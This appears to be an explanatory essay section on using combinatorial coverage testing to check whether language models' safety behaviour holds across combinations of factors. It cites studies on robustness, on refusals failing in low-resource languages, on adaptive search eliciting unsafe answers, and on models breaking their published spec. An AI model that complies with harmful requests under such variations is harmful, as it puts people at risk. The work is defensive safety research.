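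### Covering every small combination

A set of tests has *t-way coverage* if, for any *t* factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. Suppose requests vary in language, setting and length, with two values each. These four tests have two-way coverage:

| Language | Setting | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | chat | short |
| English | software tools | long |
| Spanish | chat | long |
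| Spanish | software tools | short |

Each test contains three pairs of values, so four tests cover all 12 pairs. Half of the eight full combinations are still untested, including long Spanish requests with software tools.

The savings are much larger with more factors. Ten factors can be paired in 45 ways, and each pairing has 100 pairs of values, which makes 4,500 pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, one from each pairing, so at least 100 tests are necessary.

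| *t* | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Minimum number of tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4,500 | 45 | 100 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,100,000 | 210 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 210,000,000 | 210 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 1 | 10,000,000,000 |

Real test sets are somewhat larger than the minimum, because some combinations inevitably appear more than once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) mention a tool that needs 180 tests to cover all pairs of values for 20 factors with ten values each. They estimate that covering every combination of four values would take about 20,000 tests. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, but raising *t* by one multiplies the minimum by ten.

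Training may need more examples than this. One test is enough to reveal a bug that always occurs with a certain combination, but Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one training example may not be enough to influence a model. The SCAN network needed 32 composed "jump" commands to reach 88% accuracy on the rest. If every pair had to appear 30 times, training would take at least 3,000 examples, or 30,000 for triples. Those numbers are manageable, but covering only small combinations can miss a harm that depends on a larger one. If only long Spanish requests with software tools were dangerous, all four examples in the first table would be labeled "safe", just like the three safe cells for bleach and ammonia.

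### How many factors it takes to trigger a software fault

Whether covering small combinations is enough depends on how many factors a failure involves. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data and counted the conditions required for each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

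*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares these results with those for other software. The table shows the percentage of failures that involved no more than the given number of factors.

| Factors | Medical devices | NASA system | Web browser | Web server | Network security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
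| 1 | 66 | 68 | 29 | 42 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 93 | 76 | 70 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the *interaction rule* and recommends testing all combinations of four to six values where strong assurance is needed. It says this can't guarantee finding every defect. Testing only pairs would have missed 38% of the network security failures.

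The data come from faults that people noticed and could explain. For example, only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the fault. A fault that needs eight unusual settings at once could go unnoticed for years, so faults that need many conditions may be more common than they are in these data.

The guide suggests that the pattern exists because programs make most of their decisions by checking one or two things at a time. In avionics software, 74% of 7,685 branching conditions depended on a single variable and 98% on at most three. A neural network has no such list of conditions, and its response to a request can depend slightly on every word. The most likely reason for the interaction rule therefore doesn't apply to neural networks, and experiments would have to test whether the rule itself does.

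### Testing neural networks the same way

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used combinatorial coverage to measure which combinations one machine learning dataset has and another lacks. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used it to choose training and test images of handwritten digits.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), which tested image and text classifiers on inputs altered in several ways at once, such as by blurring an image, changing its brightness and enlarging it. If a network's accuracy is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate changes, and the changes act independently, its accuracy under all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Changes are not always independent, so Arif and colleagues trained a predictor on the results for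 single changes and pairs. It estimated overall accuracy under three or four changes with an error of less than 7%. Tests of small combinations therefore seem to be mostly enough for estimating average accuracy under larger ones.

But averages can hide many vulnerable requests. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures. They tested 20 ways of degrading the picture and 20 ways of adding surface errors to the question, such as writing "b33n" for "been", each alone and in all 400 combinations of the two. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred or only the question had character errors, but it answered "brown" with both changes.

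The two Qwen models failed under at least one combination of changes on 26% to 29% of the questions they answered correctly under all 40 single changes. These failures were rare in every condition and made up fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions.

Even a question that also passed all 25 pairings of the strongest changes had an 11–14% chance of failing on at least one other combination in the set. One reason is that the changes at each strength were generated separately, so a mild version could misspell a word that the strong version left unchanged. Testing one wording therefore leaves some doubt about similar wordings, even when they mean the same thing.

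Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests for each question. They treated the type and strength of each change as four factors, so that 25 tests could cover every pair of values.

| Way of choosing 25 tests | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen models (%) |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 43–44 |
| Covering every pair of values | 53–57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68 |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80 |

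Pairwise coverage was better than chance but worse than starting with the strongest changes. Many failures depended on a particular type and strength of both changes, a combination of four values. None of these tests involved safety, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so we can't infer from the percentages how often refusals would fail.

### What a list of factors leaves out

Nobody has a complete list of the ways requests to a language model can vary, whereas a program's settings are usually documented. *ASTRAL* (2025) defines safety coverage by three factors, which are the type of harm, the writing style and the persuasion technique. In *STELLAR* (2026), Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues use eight, including politeness, slang and misspellings. They calculate that eight factors with five values each would give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test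 at five seconds per combination. Testing all of them would still miss a failure that depends on an unlisted factor, such as what the user said ten messages earlier.

In experiments on six language models, choosing tests to cover combinations of four values found about as many unsafe answers as choosing tests at random. A search that kept modifying the most promising prompts produced unsafe answers 2.2 times as often, on average, as the best alternative. Failures were easy to find in these models, since between 27% and 80% of the search's prompts produced unsafe answers. Systematic coverage should have more of an advantage when failures are rare.

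The values are also much broader than software settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo assume that testers can group values into classes whose members all behave alike. "Spanish" and "polite" are not such classes, because each covers countless sentences and a model may refuse one but not another. A covering set with one polite Spanish request tests only one of those sentences. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as any agent does when it works through a task in many steps.

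Each test may also have to be run many times. Wan and Wang had the models always choose the most probable next word, and about 90% of the failures recurred when they ran the tests again. Chatbots usually sample their words at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 5% of the time, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Repeating each of the minimum 100 tests for all pairs 59 times takes 5,900 runs. For a failure rate of 1%, the total is 29,900.

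Testing also requires judging the models' answers, and mistakes in judging can make models look worse or better than they are. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of two models with 1,836 altered versions of safety prompts. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a refusal seemed to have turned into compliance. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. In the rest, the alteration had changed the request's intent or the model had not really complied. Refusals may therefore depend on wording much less often than automated scores suggest.

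A harmless answer, however, may only mean that the model didn't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3–14 billion parameters. Of these answers, 40% were genuine refusals, and about half were language-related deflections or failed attempts to answer. In larger models, refusals were the largest group in every language. Testing the small models on a covering set would therefore have counted many failures of skill as safe behaviour, as with clumsy robots.

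### Whether a few categories are enough

Training and testing wouldn't have to cover all these combinations if most factors made no difference. A person who has learned not to deceive people doesn't need separate lessons on not lying in Spanish, by email or while booking a flight. If safe behavior depends on a few abstract categories, such as whether an action harms someone, whether that person consented and whether the action deceives anyone, training might only have to teach those. Three yes-or-no categories have eight combinations, however many languages and formats there are.

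Some evidence supports this. The model that OpenAI trained on good conduct in health conversations also behaved better on other topics, as expected if it had learned something general. Models also seem to represent harm in a similar way across languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, calculated a direction for harmfulness in each of three models with 7–9 billion parameters, using the models' activity on harmful and harmless requests in ten widely used languages. That direction also distinguished harmful from harmless requests in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Khmer.

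But the models often failed to act on this information. They refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the widely used languages and only 43.9% in the six languages with the least text. Harmful requests in those six languages tended to score lower along the harmfulness direction. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 5, and translation lowers a harmful request's score from 7 to 4 and a harmless one's from 2 to 0. The harmful request still scores higher, but the model now answers both. When Aziz and colleagues increased the models' activity along the harmfulness direction, many of the refusals returned, which is good evidence that the lower scores were part of the reason the models had stopped refusing.

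*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) likewise reports that one multilingual model represented harm in nearly the same direction in English and several Indian languages. This direction was almost orthogonal to the change in the model's activity that accompanied a refusal. A model can therefore represent harm in a general way without having a general tendency to refuse, so training has to connect the two in enough situations for the connection to hold in others.

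The language a request is written in should make no difference to whether it is harmful, so in principle better training could remove its influence on the model. Other factors can't be ignored because they determine whether a category such as "consent" or "deception" applies. Reading someone's messages is fine if they asked for help with their inbox, but a violation if the request comes from a former partner. An invented quotation is harmless in a novel but deceptive in a news report. To apply these categories correctly, a model has to consider who is asking, whose property is involved and what will happen to the result, often all at once. Abstract categories reduce the number of principles a model must learn much more than they reduce the number of situations in which it must apply them correctly.

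### When good principles conflict

A model that applies every category correctly still needs a way to handle cases where two of them conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". These values form about 5.5 million pairs, and the researchers drew 150,000 of them at random.

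For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values, along with two versions in which the user clearly favours one side. In one example, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that guarantees 50% savings from moving to the cloud, without caveats. Doing the task as instructed conflicts with the good of the business. After removing refusals and incomplete results, Zhang and colleagues had over 410,000 scenarios.

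Twelve models from four companies answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each value in the pair. The disagreement on a scenario is

*D* = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. If half the models score 1 and the other half score 4, for instance, *D* is exactly 1.5. In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced large differences across most of the models.

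They then checked five OpenAI models against the company's published *model spec*, which describes how its models should behave. Three language models judged compliance by majority vote. The table gives results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind, and "fail" includes answers whose compliance was ambiguous.

| Scenarios | At least one of the five models fails (%) | All five fail (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
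| Random | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 82.1 | 5.1 |

All five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. The last column matters more than the one before it, because varied answers are more likely to include a bad one. If five different answers all break the rules, it may be impossible to follow them all. Zhang and colleagues found such contradictions in the spec. For example, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold risky information, but the spec didn't always specify which rule took priority.

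The judges often disagreed about what the spec required. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68–77% of the time, and overall agreement was moderate (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The scenarios also contain few serious biological or chemical dangers, because the models that wrote them refused many such requests. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't estimate how often current models misbehave in ordinary use.

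Listing a combination doesn't cover it unless someone has decided what the model should do there. Grouping values doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues sorted them into 26 categories, which form only 325 pairs, but one example of a conflict between "ethical responsibility" and "efficiency" can't show how to resolve every conflict between the two.

### Choosing which combinations to test

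Developers can't test every combination, so it helps to know where failures are likely. Disagreement between models is a useful sign because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but someone has to write each scenario and run several models on it. Lu and colleagues' interference measure avoids both steps by adding up the overlaps between the internal directions for a combination's parts. With ten factors of ten values each, the 4,500 overlaps between values of different factors would be enough to rank all ten billion combinations. Developers could then write and test only the requests near the top of the list.

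Nobody has shown that this works for safety. Lu and colleagues tested their measure only on tasks where a failure is a wrong answer. High interference might damage a model's skill as well as its refusals, so a ranking based on interference could be full of requests that the model misunderstands. The ranking could also miss harmful interactions, since the directions for two chemicals may be orthogonal even though mixing the chemicals is dangerous.

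*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that interference depends on the angles and also on which concepts are active together in the data, and how strongly.

Wan and Wang's comparison suggests how to test the proposal. Researchers could use interference ranking, random choice, pairwise coverage and adaptive search to choose the same number of harmful requests each, try them on a model, and count the answers that people confirm are harmful. They would also need matched harmless requests to check that the model has the skill to carry out the combinations it seems to handle safely.
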